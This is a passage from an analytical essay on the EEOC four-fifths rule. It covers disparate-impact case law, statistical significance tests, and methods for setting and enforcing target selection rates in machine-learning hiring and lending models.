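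Memphis came closer than the Port Authority to designing its process around the four-fifths rule. In 2000 the city gave a written test to 120 police sergeants seeking promotion to lieutenant, with a pass mark of 70 that the police union had insisted on. According to the trial ruling in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee), 19 of 64 Black candidates and 38 of 56 white candidates reached 70, a pass-rate ratio of 0.44. (The totals vary slightly because the two sides disagreed about how to classify one candidate.) The psychologist who had designed the test advised the city to lower the pass mark to 66 to avoid adverse impact. He also gave everyone credit for nine faulty questions. The ratio rose to 0.83, and four Black sergeants who had scored between 57 and 65 sued.

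In the Sixth Circuit's *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), two of the three judges held that satisfying the four-fifths rule means only that the four-fifths calculation can't serve as evidence of adverse impact, and that other statistics still can. The expert for the four sergeants who sued had reported a z of 2.35 for the difference in pass rates and a gap of more than six points in average scores. The city then lost at the second step because it had never validated the pass mark of 66. One candidate who scored exactly 66 finished second in the final ranking, which suggests the written test was a poor guide to overall performance. The court upheld promotions and back pay for all four sergeants.

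The evidence on pass rates was weaker than the ruling suggests. The standard formula gives a z of 2.1 for the counts in the table, not 2.35, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If one more Black candidate had passed, z would have fallen to 1.9. Memphis would have had a good argument under *Waisome*, where two hypothetical passes were enough to discount the gap. The difference in average scores was stronger evidence, but the city had excluded the four sergeants for missing its pass mark.

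*Stagi* concerned a rule at Amtrak, the national passenger railway, that required union employees to spend a year in their current job before applying for a management post. Two women who had lost management jobs in a restructuring went back to union jobs, and the rule barred them from applying for vacancies, including posts they had once held. For each vacancy that a union employee had filled, the plaintiffs' expert treated everyone in that employee's previous job as a possible candidate. He combined the resulting 716 pools and found that women's eligibility rate was 96.8 percent of men's, a gap of 3.86 standard deviations.

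Amtrak's expert instead compared women with men within each pool, and found only about six more ineligible women than expected across some 600 vacancies. Both results could be correct, since pooling can create a gap that no single job shows. This could happen if more women than men worked in jobs with many recent arrivals. A second expert for the plaintiffs replied that the one-year rule affected how long people stayed in these jobs, so comparing only within each job could hide the rule's effect. The Third Circuit called the case "a close call" but held that Amtrak couldn't have it dismissed before trial. It saw no reason to rule out pooling, which makes it easier to distinguish a real gap from chance. The opinion is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent.

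The ratio was higher still in *Jones*, at 0.99. The Boston Police Department tested officers' hair for drugs every year, and from 1999 to 2006 about 99 percent of tests on Black officers and cadets were negative, as were nearly all tests on white ones. But Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine at nearly five times the rate of their white colleagues (55 of 4,222 tests, compared with 30 of 10,885). The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the trial judge dismissed the failure rates as irrelevant because the EEOC's rule is about "selection" rates.

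The First Circuit reversed the ruling and illustrated its flaw with an example. Suppose a policy led a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. The policy would pass the four-fifths rule because 82 percent of the Black officers would keep their jobs, compared with all of the white officers. If the same department gave raises to 12 white officers and three Black ones, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate would be 0.60 and the policy would fail, though it would affect far fewer people and do much less harm. Counting firings as selections would not solve the problem, because the department would then fail the rule if it fired a single Black officer and nobody else.

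One weakness of the z test in *Jones* was that it treated every test the department gave as an independent event, although many of the same people were tested year after year. The court put this objection aside because the department raised it too late and didn't show that the repetition had affected the z test's outcome. In at least three of the eight years, the gap was significant on that year's figures alone. The same problem would arise for an online hiring tool if people applied through it several times.

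Before *Jones*, the Seventh Circuit considered a similar claim in *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001). The Black pass rate was 98 percent of the white rate, but the court let the claim go forward because the gap was more than five standard deviations.

### Whether a gap must also matter in practice

With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The First Circuit's example was a coin that lands on tails in 50.1 percent of a million tosses. A fair coin would rarely produce that result, but the bias amounts to one extra tail per thousand tosses. Employers have argued that plaintiffs should also have to show *practical significance*, meaning a gap large enough to matter, and they usually propose four-fifths as the measure.

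The Guidelines give some support for requiring practical significance, because a gap that passes four-fifths can still count as adverse impact where it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The First Circuit accepted that this is the most natural reading. It also conceded that a tiny gap is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and that an employer trying to remove one could easily fail to reduce it. In her *Isabel* dissent, Judge Alice Batchelder wrote that employers had relied on four-fifths as a clear line for 20 years, and that the majority had taken it away without saying which tests should replace it or how to apply them. She thought the 15-percentage-point gap in Memphis was too small to matter in practice.

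The First Circuit refused to make practical significance a requirement, mainly because nobody could define it. Statisticians have no accepted cut-off for it, and the importance of a gap depends on what people lose. A lower score on one part of a promotion test matters much less than being fired as a drug user. The Third Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Stagi* with a simpler argument. It reasoned that the first step is to determine whether the practice caused a disparity, and that a significance test is enough to rule out chance.

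The First Circuit also thought two other requirements would keep trivial cases out of court. Proving that a small gap is statistically significant takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often lack. And a plaintiff who proves a significant gap can still lose if the practice is job-related and no workable alternative would reduce the gap. The smaller the gap, the harder it is to prove that an alternative would reduce it, and the court said that a plaintiff who relies on a large sample must prove this with as much confidence as the gap itself.

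Statistical significance is much easier to show in automated hiring, because a large employer that runs every applicant through one model will often have enough data to make a small gap significant. Under *Jones*, a significant gap would be enough even at a ratio above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues counted only pymetrics positions with ratios below 0.8, so the number open to challenge could be higher than they reported.

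*Jones* reached the second hurdle when it returned to the First Circuit in 2016. The remaining questions were whether the hair test was justified and whether the department had refused a better alternative. *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, reports that the officers had proposed a series of random urine tests for anyone whose hair test was positive. The court held that a jury could reasonably find this approach as accurate as the hair test alone, so the department was not entitled to win without a trial.

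A ratio above four-fifths therefore carries more weight in some courts than in others. An employer in New York can cite *Waisome* and argue that its ratio is persuasive evidence, particularly if changing one or two decisions would make the gap statistically insignificant. In Boston, the same employer would have to justify any statistically significant gap. A company that uses one model across the country should plan for the stricter approach.

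In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would also make plaintiffs prove that the challenged practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. A z test alone can't prove this, because a gap that isn't due to chance could still come from, for example, a difference in experience between the groups.

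The opinion doesn't bind the courts, so private plaintiffs can still rely on the earlier cases. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its planned rescission of parts of the Guidelines to the White House for review. Rescission could weaken employers' position in private suits, because the four-fifths rule and the phrase about practical significance come from the Guidelines, while the two-or-three-standard-deviations test comes from the Supreme Court and would survive.

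## Deriving target rates from the ratio

If group A is the reference group, with a selection rate of r_A, and group B has a rate of r_B, the four-fifths rule sets one limit on the two target rates:

r_B ≥ 0.8 r_A

Rates of 50 and 40 percent satisfy the four-fifths rule, and so do rates of 5 and 4 percent. Each additional group adds another inequality of the same kind, but none of these inequalities sets any group's actual rate. To calculate the rates, a designer needs another fact, which in hiring is usually the number of places to fill.

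### With a fixed number of places

Let K be the number of places, and n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants. If the employer fills every place, the offers to the two groups add up to K:

n_A r_A + n_B r_B = K

Setting group B exactly at the threshold means replacing r_B with 0.8 r_A, which gives:

r_A = K / (n_A + 0.8 n_B) and r_B = 0.8 r_A

In the running example, r_A is 200 / (600 + 320), or 21.7 percent, and r_B is 17.4 percent. These rates give 130.4 offers to A and 69.6 to B. Rounding to 130 and 70 gives a ratio of 0.81, which passes, but 131 and 69 gives 0.79, which fails. The unadjusted model selected 150 people from A and 50 from B, so the 130/70 split moves 20 offers from A to B.

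These rates are one end of a range. The employer could also make 120 offers to A and 80 to B, which gives both groups a rate of 20 percent, or go as far as 110 and 90, where B becomes the reference group and A has a ratio of 0.81. In total, 21 whole-number splits satisfy the rule. The formula produces the one closest to what the model was already doing, which may appeal to an employer that trusts the model, but nothing in the rule favors it over the other 20.

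The number of places and the make-up of the pool determine the level of the rates. With 400 places and the same applicants, both rates would double. If the next round brought 400 applicants from A and 600 from B, the old rates would fill only 191 of the 200 places, and the formula would give new rates of 22.7 and 18.2 percent. The designer therefore has to forecast who will apply or wait until applications close. With more than 920 places for the original 1,000 applicants, the formula gives A a rate above 100 percent. No adjustment is necessary then, because an employer that accepted all 600 applicants from A would still have places for at least 320 of the 400 from B, which is four-fifths of them.

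The same steps work for three groups. Say 500 people apply from A, 300 from B and 200 from C, again for 200 places. With B and C both at the threshold, A's rate is K / (n_A + 0.8 n_B + 0.8 n_C), or 22.2 percent, and theirs is 17.8 percent. The nearest whole numbers are 111, 53 and 36, but they leave B with a ratio of 0.796, so the employer has to move one offer from A to B. It could also make 106, 52 and 42 offers, which gives C almost the same rate as A and still keeps B above 0.8. The rule compares each group only with the top group, so it doesn't determine how to divide the places that don't go to A between B and C.

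### How much margin to leave

A designer who treats the target rates as exact quotas will meet them except for rounding. A model may instead apply them as long-run averages, for example through fixed score cut-offs, and the actual rates will then vary slightly from one set of applicants to the next. If the long-run rates were exactly 21.7 and 17.4 percent, the observed ratio would fall below 0.8 about half the time.

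With 1,000 applicants and a target ratio of 0.9, the employer would still fail the four-fifths rule about 19 percent of the time. Even if both groups had equal long-run selection rates, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 9 percent of the time. With 10,000 applicants, a target of 0.9 would fail less than 1 percent of the time. Failure by chance is more likely with more groups, because any of them can fall short. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates, for up to ten groups with the same true pass rate, how many applicants each group needs before the lowest expected pass rate is at least four-fifths of the highest.

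The size of the margin therefore depends on how often the employer is willing to fail, and the rule doesn't set an acceptable failure rate either. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach, arguing that the four-fifths rule and the usual significance test both have drawbacks, whether used separately or together. Such an approach could let a designer aim for a stated probability that the true ratio is above 0.8.

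### With no fixed number of places

Most lenders can approve as many or as few applicants as they like, so the equation that produced 21.7 and 17.4 percent is missing. Consider a lender that approves 60 percent of applicants from A and 40 percent from B, a ratio of 0.67, with 1,000 applicants in each group. At least three changes would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8:

| | Approved from A | Approved from B | Ratio | Total loans |
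|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| Raise B's rate | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 1,080 |
| Keep the total the same | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| Cut A's rate | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 900 |

Infinitely many other pairs of rates have the same ratio, since multiplying both rates by the same number leaves it unchanged. Raising B's rate gives loans to 80 more people from B, while cutting A's rate denies loans to 100 more people from A and gives no additional loans to B. Comparing denial rates makes the cut look better, even though it results in 180 fewer loans than raising B's rate. B's denial rate is 1.3 times A's after the increase (52 against 40 percent) and 1.2 times A's after the cut (60 against 50 percent).

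The same thing can happen in hiring when the number of places is flexible. The 1979 questions and answers from the EEOC and the other agencies describe an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies concluded that the figures indicated adverse impact only for American Indians. (They evidently counted exactly 0.8 as a pass, which the regulation leaves open.) The employer could correct this by hiring 48 percent of American Indian applicants. It could also cut the white rate to 56.25 percent, which would raise all three ratios without increasing the number of minority applicants hired.

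To choose between raising B's rate and cutting A's, a lender needs to know how likely the 80 extra borrowers are to repay, what a default would cost them and the lender, and what the 100 borrowers from A would lose. The ratio contains none of this information. If people from B just below the current cut-off are likely to repay, the lender can raise B's rate at a profit, and cutting A's would be wasteful. If they are likely to default, the extra loans could harm the people they were supposed to help. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2020), which presents a later version of the method for setting rates, notes that in some applications it matters whether fairness comes from more acceptances or more rejections. The designer has to decide between them, and the paper's classifier can then apply that choice.

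### The ratio that a significance test allows

Since most courts look at statistical significance, a designer might work backwards from the z test instead. With N applicants and an overall selection rate of p, the largest gap that stays within 1.96 standard deviations is:

d = 1.96 √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

To keep the overall rate at p, the designer adds part of this gap to A's rate and subtracts the rest from B's:

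r_A = p + d(n_B/N) and r_B = p − d(n_A/N)

For an employer with 6,000 applicants from A and 4,000 from B that selects 20 percent of all applicants, d is 1.6 percentage points. The selection rates are 20.6 percent for A and 19.0 percent for B, so the lowest ratio that passes is about 0.92. The employer would make 1,238 offers to A and 762 to B. The four-fifths formula would give 1,304 and 696, with selection rates 5.3 standard deviations apart.

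The lowest ratio that passes depends heavily on the size of the pool and on how selective the employer is. The following figures assume that A always makes up 60 percent of applicants:

| Applicants | 5% selected | 20% selected | 50% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At a selection rate of 20 percent, the significance test becomes stricter than the four-fifths rule at about 1,350 applicants, and the lowest passing ratio approaches 1 as the pool grows. That ratio rises more slowly when one group is small. If only 5 percent of the 10,000 applicants came from B, a ratio of 0.82 would pass. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva (*Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies*) used simulations to show that under significance tests, the size of the applicant pool affects a finding of adverse impact more than the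 extent of the discrimination does. Their objection that this is perverse has some merit, but an employer that screens 100,000 people still has to plan for it.

The pool can also grow over time. An employer that selected 130 people from A and 70 from B would have a z of 1.6 for the year, but if it repeated those numbers the following year, the combined z would be 2.3.

Meeting a fixed ratio of 0.8 therefore does not rule out a finding of adverse impact, as the EEOC and the other agencies explained in 1979. They gave the hypothetical example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record that disqualified 10 percent of Hispanic people nationwide and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The ratio of the groups' pass rates would be 0.94, but the agencies would still treat the rule as having adverse impact, because the figures covered the whole country and Hispanic people were two and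 a half times as likely to be disqualified.

The ratio from the z test also needs a margin, because a model with long-run rates exactly at the limit would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations about half the time. To keep that risk to about 5 percent with 10,000 applicants, the designer would have to aim for a ratio of about 0.99, which is close to giving both groups the same rate. Ko's *Big Enough To Matter* covers the debate over whether the gap must also matter in practice. A court that required this would accept a lower ratio.

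### A floor is different from a target

The EEOC and the other agencies designed four-fifths as a floor below which a selection-rate ratio triggers scrutiny. In 1979 they said this did not mean they would tolerate "up to 20% discrimination", because discrimination can be present whatever the difference in selection rates, and the threshold is only a basis for "an initial inference".

An investigator can draw that inference only if the ratio is a by-product of how the employer chooses people. One employer might test for skills the job requires and have a ratio of 0.85, while another tests for something irrelevant that members of B tend to lack and has a ratio of 0.50. If both tune their models to reach 0.80, the investigator can no longer tell them apart. The second employer may still use its irrelevant test to choose among the members of B.

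Setting target rates so that their ratio is exactly four-fifths can also take jobs away from the group with the lower rate. If a model would have selected 124 people from A and 76 from B, the ratio of their selection rates would have been 0.92. An employer that lowered the ratio to four-fifths would move six offers from B to A, creating most of the gap it then reported as acceptable.

If a thousand employers did this, each with the same numbers of applicants and places as in the running example, they would make about 70,000 offers to members of B, compared with 80,000 at equal rates. Each employer's gap would be 1.6 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant, but the combined gap would be more than 50 standard deviations. If employers then trained their next models on these decisions, the base rates in the new data would already have a ratio of about 0.8, and a later designer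 could mistake the old target for a natural difference between the groups.

The Justice Department opposes the Guidelines partly because it thinks employers will treat the floor as a target. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and that the Guidelines therefore work as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The 1978 preamble, which describes employers who were already hiring to the four-fifths figure, supports part of this argument. In 1979 the agencies also told employers that instead of validating their original procedure, they could switch to a lawful alternative that eliminated adverse impact, which made reaching the threshold more attractive.

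But the Guidelines let an employer justify a low ratio, and changing a procedure is different from setting each group's rate. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves state-law claims in place, so employers still have reason to check their ratios.

### Other sources for the number

A designer can also choose target rates without starting from the four-fifths ratio. The table applies four other methods to the running example, with 200 places, 600 applicants from A and 400 from B. We assume that, in past records, 25 percent of A and 12.5 percent of B received the favourable label.

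| Method | Information needed | Rate for A | Rate for B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four-fifths | Places and applicants from each group | 21.7% | 17.4% | 0.80 |
| Equal rates | Places and total applicants | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Average of the base rates | Past labels for each group | 18.75% | 18.75% | 1.00 |
| Qualified labour market | Each group's share of qualified workers, plus places and applicants | 24% | 14% | 0.58 |
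| Estimate of unbiased labels | How often past decisions were wrong for each group, plus places and applicants | 22.1% | 16.8% | 0.76 |

Equal rates are the easiest to calculate. *Demographic parity*, the fairness criterion that all groups should have the same selection rate, requires a ratio of 1. If the number of places, K, is fixed, the rate for every group is K divided by the total number of applicants. If it isn't fixed, demographic parity, like the four-fifths rule, doesn't determine the actual rates, because a lender could approve 60 percent of both groups or 40 percent of both.

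One way to set a single target rate for both groups is to average their base rates. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggested this in 2018, along with using the higher or the lower base rate, as natural options. In census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year, the base rates for two racial groups were 15.6 and 26.7 percent, so the average was 21.1 percent. They preferred the average because the classifier could more easily move both groups' rates part of the way than move one group's rate all the way to the other's.

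In the 2020 version, Kehrenberg and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy each choice must cost. If 12.5 percent of B's records have the favourable label and the model selects 25 percent of B, at least 12.5 percent of its decisions about B must disagree with the records. Overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed:

1 − w_A|r_A − b_A| − w_B|r_B − b_B|

where w is a group's share of the applicants and b is its base rate. In the running example, selecting 25 percent of both groups allows an accuracy of up to 95 percent, against 93.75 percent for the average. The higher base rate always has the better ceiling when the disadvantaged group is also the smaller one, but all the disagreement then falls on that group. The average divides it equally, which the researchers consider fairer.

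This is a weak basis for deciding who gets a job. The ceiling measures agreement with past labels, and designers usually set target rates because those labels may be biased. The average also doesn't account for the number of places. At 18.75 percent the employer would make 187 or 188 offers and leave about a dozen places empty, while at 25 percent it would make 250 offers, more than it has places for. Weighting the average by group size fixes this, but the result is 20 percent, the same as with equal rates.

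Using the qualified labour market means giving each group a share of the offers equal to its share of the people who could do the job. The designer has to decide which qualifications count and how far people would travel to work, then find figures for each group. If members of B made up 28 percent of qualified workers, as in the earlier example of the city, they would get 56 of the 200 offers and their ratio would be 0.58. If they made up half, as in the borough, they would get 100 offers, and A would become the group below four-fifths, at 0.67. In 1979 the EEOC and the other agencies said they would generally not act on a low ratio among applicants if the employer had shown over a substantial period that it was making appropriate use of the groups available in the relevant labour force. The weakness of this measure is that earlier discrimination in schools and workplaces may have affected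 who is qualified.

A designer can also set targets by qualification within the applicant pool. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of their method that sets a separate target rate for each value of a legitimate factor and applies that rate to both groups. Suppose the job really requires a driving licence, which 500 applicants from A and 250 from B hold. Treating licence holders equally then means selecting 26.7 percent of them from each group, or about 133 people from A and 67 from B. The ratio of selection rates among all applicants is about 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule even though qualified people in both groups are selected at the same rate.

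An estimate of what unbiased labels would show is the closest match to the number that Kehrenberg and colleagues say the designer must know. Their equations imply that a group's target rate is its past acceptance rate times the share of those acceptances that were right, plus its past rejection rate times the share of those rejections that were wrong. The training data contain the acceptance and rejection rates but don't show which decisions were right. An employer could estimate the two missing shares by having people reassess a random sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' groups.

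Suppose the reviewers decide that 10 percent of past acceptances in both groups were mistakes, along with 2 percent of rejections from A and 8 percent of rejections from B. The corrected rate for A is 0.9 × 25 + 0.02 × 75, or 24 percent, and for B it is 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.08 × 87.5, or 18.25 percent. Those rates would fill 217 places, so the employer has to scale them down to the 22.1 and 16.8 percent in the table. The ratio of B's rate to A's, 0.76, comes from the evidence about past mistakes, and different evidence could have produced a much higher or lower ratio.

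The estimate is also very uncertain. If the 8 percent figure came from 200 rejected applications, the true share could plausibly lie between about 4 and 12 percent, which would put B's ratio between about 0.62 and 0.90 even if every other figure were exact. The reviewers may also share the biases of the people who made the original decisions. Lenders who use repayment to check past decisions can see whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

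## Putting the target rates into a classifier and checking the result

In the running example, the designer needs target rates of 21.7 percent for group A and 17.4 percent for group B to put B's rate at exactly four-fifths of A's. The unadjusted model selects 25 percent of A and 12.5 percent of B. To reach the targets, the designer can change what the model learns from past records, constrain its training, or give each group its own cut-off after training. These methods differ in how closely the actual rates match the targets and in whether the employer must know an applicant's group when making the decision.

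### Training towards a target rate

Kehrenberg and colleagues assume that some past decisions were wrong. Each record has a label, y, which is 1 if the applicant got an offer and 0 otherwise. They add a *target label*, t, which is 1 if an unbiased process would have made an offer. t is latent, meaning nobody has observed it. The model learns to predict t from records labeled only with y.

To connect the two labels, the designer gives each group a pair of *transition probabilities*. One is the chance that the records show an offer when t is 1, and the other is the chance that they show an offer when t is 0. Both follow from the group's base rate, b, and its target rate, r. If the target is above the base rate:

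P(y = 1 | t = 1) = b / r and P(y = 1 | t = 0) = 0

If the target is below the base rate:

P(y = 1 | t = 1) = 1 and P(y = 1 | t = 0) = (b − r) / (1 − r)

With the base rates assumed earlier, the running example gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% | 12.5% |
| Target rate | 21.7% | 17.4% |
| Chance of a recorded offer if t is 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a recorded offer if t is 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

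In records of 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, this treats about 20 of B's rejections as mistakes, along with about 20 of A's offers. It doesn't say which ones. All of B's past offers and all of A's past rejections stand, because Kehrenberg and colleagues wanted the target labels to agree with the records as often as the target rates allow. (The pseudocode in their 2018 version would give B a second probability of 0.15 instead of 0, which contradicts the explanation beside it. The 2020 pseudocode is correct.)

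Training then repeats four steps for each record:

1. The model looks at the applicant's features and produces a score, p, its estimate of the chance that t is 1.
2. The program converts p into the chance that the records show an offer, using the two probabilities for the applicant's group: q = P(y = 1 | t = 1) × p + P(y = 1 | t = 0) × (1 − p).
3. It compares q with what happened. The likelihood of the record is q if the applicant got an offer and 1 − q if not.
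4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the record more likely.

If the model gives a rejected applicant from B a score of 0.8, the likelihood of that rejection in ordinary training would be 0.2, and the model would lower its scores for similar people. Here q is 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.58, so the likelihood is 0.42 and the rejection lowers those scores about a third as strongly. A rejected applicant from A with the same score lowers them as strongly as in ordinary training. Over many records, the model becomes more likely to give high scores to people who resemble B's rejected applicants.

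After training, the employer drops the conversion and uses p alone. The program needed each person's group only in step 2, so the finished model can make decisions without group data.

The 2020 version of the method sets one target rate for both groups, which is enough for equal rates but not for a ratio of 0.8. A designer aiming at four-fifths needs the form in the 2018 version, where Kehrenberg and colleagues first write a separate target for each group. Their experiments on selection rates all used a common target, so they give no direct evidence on unequal ones. A model that doesn't take group membership as an input can select 21.7 percent of one group and 17.4 percent of the other only if other features separate the groups to the right degree.

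The method also assumes that past bias fell evenly within each group, so that among people from B who deserved an offer, the strongest candidate was as likely to be rejected as a borderline one. This simplifies the math but is often implausible, since a biased interviewer may still hire an outstanding applicant. An employer whose reviewers have reassessed old applications can at least replace the default probabilities with its own. If 10 percent of B's past offers and 8 percent of its rejections were mistakes, as in the earlier example, the two probabilities for B become 0.62 and 0.02.

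### Requested and delivered rates

Kehrenberg and colleagues tested the method on the census income data mentioned earlier, about 31,000 usable records with 12 features each. They set the same target for both groups, the average of the two base rates, so a perfect result would have been a ratio of 1. They repeated each test on ten random splits of the data, using logistic regression and a more flexible model called a Gaussian process. The 2018 results were:

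| Model | Ratio, women to men | Accuracy | Ratio, two racial groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, no target | 0.32 | 85.4% | 0.56 | 85.3% |
| With target | 0.65 | 84.6% | 0.62 | 85.3% |
| With target and group as an input | 0.71 | 84.5% | 0.89 | 85.0% |
| Logistic regression, no target | 0.33 | 84.7% | 0.57 | 84.6% |
| With target | 0.67 | 83.9% | 0.73 | 84.4% |
| With target and group as an input | 0.71 | 83.8% | 1.03 | 84.3% |

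The target doubled the ratio for women and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is a good tradeoff. But the designers had set a target of 1.0 and got between 0.65 and 0.71, so every version would have failed the four-fifths rule for sex. For race, the model passed only when it was given each person's race.

The 2020 results look much better, but much of the difference comes from the test data. The ratio for women rose from 0.54 to 0.87 with the Gaussian process and from 0.52 to 0.93 with logistic regression. Kehrenberg and colleagues had discarded test records until the high earners and the low earners were each half men and half women. Even the models without a target improved from about 0.3 to more than 0.5.

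They balanced the data because a method aimed at equal rates is based on the assumption that the original labels are wrong, so it makes little sense to check its predictions against them. This is a fair argument about accuracy but a weaker one about the ratio, which doesn't use the labels. An employer can't discard applicants until the pool is balanced, so the 2018 figures are a better guide to the results it would get.

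Selection rates can also miss their target level. In the 2020 tests, a target of 20 percent typically produced a selection rate of about 15 percent, which Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute to imperfect classifiers. For example, with a 20 percent target, a model that selects 60 percent of the people whose target label is 1 and 4 percent of the rest has an overall selection rate of 0.6 × 20 + 0.04 × 80, or 15.2 percent.

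If both groups' selection rates in the running example fell a quarter below target, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the employer would make only 150 offers for 200 places. It could fill the other 50 by lowering the cut-off for everyone, but that would also change the ratio, as the earlier table of cut-offs shows. If one group fell further below its target than the other, the ratio would not be 0.80 even before the cut-off was lowered. A designer should therefore measure the actual selection rates on records the model has not seen, and adjust the targets given to the classifier until those rates match the intended ones.

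The census data are a convenient substitute for hiring records, but the label is a person's income, not an employer's decision. The experiment shows how far the method can move selection rates, but not whether the people it newly selected were those a biased employer had wrongly rejected.

### A separate cut-off for each group

An employer can meet its targets exactly by leaving the model alone. It ranks each group's applicants by score, then makes offers to the top 130 from A and the top 70 from B. The employer has to know every applicant's group when it decides, and it will turn down some people from A who scored higher than people it accepts from B. (Whether an employer may do this is a question for legal review.)

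This method also makes good use of the scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule that selects groups at equal rates always uses group-specific cut-offs. The reasoning carries over to unequal targets. Once the employer has decided on 130 and 70, it can't do better than take the top scorers from each list, provided that a higher score means a better candidate within each group.

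Many employers and most lenders decide on applicants as they arrive, so they can't rank everyone first and have to estimate the cut-offs from earlier data. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit that estimates cut-offs this way. The eight evaluations included bar exams, consumer loans and farm lending, but not hiring.

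The tool was most useful where the model started with a large gap in selection rates. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and data set that started above 20 percentage points. Where the gap started below 5 points, the tool widened it in three cases out of four. All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not trained on. Both precautions are easy to take, and they matter because a cut-off based on a handful of people is mostly noise and a model's scores for its own training records can be misleadingly good.

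Narla also found that the tool gave different results on identical runs. To meet its target precisely, it sometimes chooses at random between two cut-offs, so the same applicant could pass one run and fail the next. Fixing the tool's random seed made the results repeatable, but chance still decided some cases near the cut-offs, which an employer would find hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

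### Constraints during training

A constraint lets the designer train the model for accuracy while limiting the gap between groups. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted to use the four-fifths rule as the limit, in a general form called the p%-rule, which requires the lower selection rate divided by the higher one to be at least p percent. This ratio is difficult to optimise because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each person falls. A small change to the model often moves nobody across the cut-off, so the ratio stays the same and can't be used to calculate which changes would help.

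Zafar and colleagues replaced the ratio with a covariance, which measures how closely group membership goes with a person's distance from the cut-off. The designer sets a maximum covariance, c, and the program finds the most accurate model within that limit. In the paper's tests, lower values of c gave higher ratios, but the researchers could not find a formula connecting the two because the relationship depends on the model and the data. The ratio counts only who passes, while the covariance depends on how far people are from the cut-off, so a few very high scorers in B can offset many who narrowly miss. A designer who wants a ratio of 0.8 has to try several values of c and measure the ratio each time.

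The constraint also doesn't determine whether the ratio improves through more acceptances or more rejections. On census data, Zafar and colleagues' models accepted more women and fewer men. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else, the models improved the ratio only by rejecting younger and older clients whom the unconstrained model had accepted, because this reduced accuracy less. Since a bank looking for customers wouldn't want that, Zafar and colleagues added a version that protects people the unconstrained model accepted, but it was less accurate at the same ratio. With target rates, the designer chooses between more acceptances and more rejections before training starts.

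*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that works with almost any type of model. The program trains a model, checks which group's selection rate is furthest from the overall rate, increases the penalty for errors that widen this gap, and trains again. After many rounds, it combines the models into a classifier that picks one of them at random to make each decision.

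In the version for selection rates, the designer sets the largest permitted difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. The ratio between groups that this limit allows depends on the overall rate. If the employer in the running example selects 20 percent of all applicants, a limit of 2.6 percentage points allows B's rate to fall to about four-fifths of A's. If it selects only 5 percent, the same limit would allow rates of 6.7 percent for A and 2.4 percent for B, a ratio of 0.36.

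But the method accepts any constraint that is linear in the groups' selection rates, including the four-fifths rule written as 0.8 r_A − r_B ≤ 0. A designer could even require r_B to be 17.4 percent. The method therefore suits the four-fifths rule better than one would expect from its standard settings, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't test these constraints.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with separate cut-offs on four data sets. The cut-offs removed the gap almost completely, but the constrained models were sometimes more accurate for the same gap. The comparison favours the constrained models in one respect, because every model received the protected attribute as an input, even though Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that their method doesn't need it when making decisions. Kehrenberg and colleagues' results for race show how much this input can matter.

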